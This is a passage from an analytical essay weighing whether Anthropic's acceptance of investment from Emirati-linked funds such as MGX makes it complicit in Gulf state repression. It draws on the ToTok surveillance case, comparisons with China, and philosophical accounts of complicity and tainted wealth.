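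Company records connect ToTok to G42, and Marczak's matching of names and birthdays connects it to Sheikh Tahnoon's family. The evidence that officials read the messages is weaker. It comes from anonymous American sources and the former G42 engineer who spoke to WIRED, and although their accounts agree, outsiders can't check them.

Nothing public shows that profits from Anthropic have paid for surveillance, and ToTok suggests that they wouldn't need to, since its makers largely reused an existing app called YeeCall. A government that can watch its population this cheaply gains little from another $20 billion, but chip controls won't stop it either. The record matters mainly as evidence about Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs the firm that owns the shares.

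### Tokson's charge of cynicism

Matthew Tokson, the Utah law professor who thought Anthropic's stance looked cynical, told The Intercept that the UAE is, like China, "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He reasoned that a company that truly hated such governments would not let one of them own part of it. He suspected that the patriotic language was instead meant to get Washington to regulate AI companies less, by presenting their profits as a matter of national security.

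The suggested motive, using China as an excuse for weak rules, fits Anthropic poorly. In its 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic warned that a close race could make governments reluctant to regulate AI. A company that wanted that outcome would be unlikely to warn against it. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Tokson could answer that this is exactly the light regulation he had in mind, but other AI companies opposed even that law.

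His comparison between the UAE and China is harder to dismiss. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic condemns the Chinese Communist Party for censoring speech and repressing dissidents. The Intercept reports that Emirati dissidents face torture, and that speech that damages "national unity" can be punished with life imprisonment or death. It also cites a State Department report with credible accounts of disappearances and Emirati repression abroad. If these abuses are Anthropic's reason for opposing China, the company needs to explain why they don't count against Abu Dhabi.

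### How the Gulf states differ from China

The obvious explanation is that the Gulf states are much less dangerous to other countries than China is. China has 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest economy and a military that could fight the United States. The UAE has about 11 million people, most of them foreign workers, and Qatar has about three million. Neither could dominate the world's democracies, however many chips it had.

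The Emirates and Qatar also lack an independent frontier programme. Abu Dhabi's researchers have released models such as the Falcon series, but these are well behind the best American and Chinese ones. Both countries are American security partners, so Washington can put pressure on them in ways it can't with Beijing. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to get American chips, which no Chinese company would have done.

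The alliance is the least reliable of these differences. CSIS counted the UAE among the "swing states" in the technological competition between America and China, and an Emirati official told its researchers that the country had to separate from China only in an "isolated part of our economy". An American partner can also do serious harm without consulting Washington. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Financial Times report that American intelligence believed G42 had provided technology that improved China's missiles. They also cite evidence that the UAE arms the Rapid Support Forces, a militia fighting in Sudan's civil war, though the UAE denies doing so.

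Anthropic has made part of this case, but not about its own investors. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks non-democratic countries with large data centres below China as a risk, partly because most are less repressive, but it doesn't say that this makes them acceptable shareholders. The published parts of the memo don't compare these countries with China.

Freedom House's scores offer some support for the claim about repression. In the 2024 edition, China received 9 out of 100 and the UAE received 18. But both scores are near the bottom of the scale, and Saudi Arabia scored lower than China.

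In his own essay, Amodei considered a world in which several autocracies have powerful AI and none can conquer the others. Each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI with which to resist. He concluded that democracies should try to stop such regimes from emerging even if none could dominate the rest. A small, friendly country can be that kind of autocracy as easily as a large, hostile one. The differences from China are therefore a good reason to worry less about the balance of power, but they would not protect Emirati dissidents from repression.

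### What kind of wrong would it be?

People who object to Anthropic's Gulf money often conflate several accusations. They might mean that Anthropic causes harm, contributes to harm that others cause, benefits from wealth its investors had no right to, or makes a repressive government look respectable.

Anthropic would cause harm itself if, for example, its engineers built a surveillance system for G42. No public evidence suggests that it has done anything like this.

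The philosophers Chiara Lepora, who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin analyse contributions to other people's wrongs in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main examples is the aid given to Rwandan refugees in 1994, in camps where the organisers of the genocide held power and took some of the supplies. The aid workers saved lives and also helped murderers. Lepora and Goodin think that someone can be complicit in a wrong and still do the right thing overall.

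They judge complicity by how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is (including what they knew), and how much the contribution matters. They multiply these factors, so the blame is small if any one is close to zero. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to the blame. An act can count as a contribution if it might have made the difference, even if it didn't, so saying that the fund would have found the money elsewhere isn't a complete defence.

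On this account, Anthropic is slightly complicit. Emirati repression is a serious wrong, and Amodei knew that the investment would probably enrich dictators. But Anthropic's contribution to the repression is small and indirect, and there is no sign that the company shares its purpose. The investment at first moved cash out of Abu Dhabi, and when MGX sells its shares, the money will come from the buyers, not from Anthropic.

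Even slight complicity needs a justification, and the aid workers had a much better one than Anthropic, because refugees would have died without them. In July 2025, Anthropic could plausibly claim that Gulf capital guarded against the risk of falling behind, but by 2026 it had plenty of other investors. The more easily Anthropic could have replaced the money, the less good came from taking it, and the harder it is to justify even a small wrong.

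The accusation about tainted wealth doesn't depend on what MGX does with its profits. In *Blood Oil* (2016), the philosopher Leif Wenar argues that a country's natural resources belong to its people, a principle that most governments have accepted by joining the main human rights treaties. Rulers can sell the oil on the people's behalf only if the people can find out about the sales, discuss them and object without fear. Where they can't, Wenar thinks the buyer is in effect receiving stolen goods. International custom nonetheless treats whoever controls the territory as the oil's rightful seller.

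Wenar wrote mainly about buying oil, but his reasoning also applies to the funds that hold the proceeds. Emirati citizens receive generous public services, and many may be happy with how their rulers invest. Under Wenar's test that isn't enough, because those who are unhappy can't safely say so. If he is right, Anthropic accepted money that its investors had no authority to spend, and this would be true even if MGX spent all its profits on new medicines.

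The argument applies to almost everyone, since nearly all people use products made with such oil. Wenar recognises this and mostly wants governments to change the law so that importers stop buying from rulers who fail the test. This resembles Amodei's point that it is hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit. But Anthropic could refuse an investor much more easily than a shopper can avoid tainted oil, because Anthropic knew who was offering it money, whereas a shopper can't find out whose oil went into a plastic bottle.

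Finally, Anthropic may make its investors look more respectable. Lepora and Goodin distinguish consorting with wrongdoers from contributing to their wrongs, although consorting can become a contribution if it helps the wrongdoers gain acceptance. Anthropic's reputation makes an association with it unusually valuable. According to Varghese, MGX said when it took part in the May 2026 round that the money would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". The investment could therefore let MGX present itself as a supporter of safe AI, even though researchers have linked its chairman to spyware.

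MGX gains only limited respectability from its connection to Anthropic, because it had worked with Microsoft, BlackRock and OpenAI before Anthropic named it as an investor. Anthropic can't take back the profits, but it could reduce this benefit by describing Emirati surveillance as plainly as it describes China's. It is not known to have done so.
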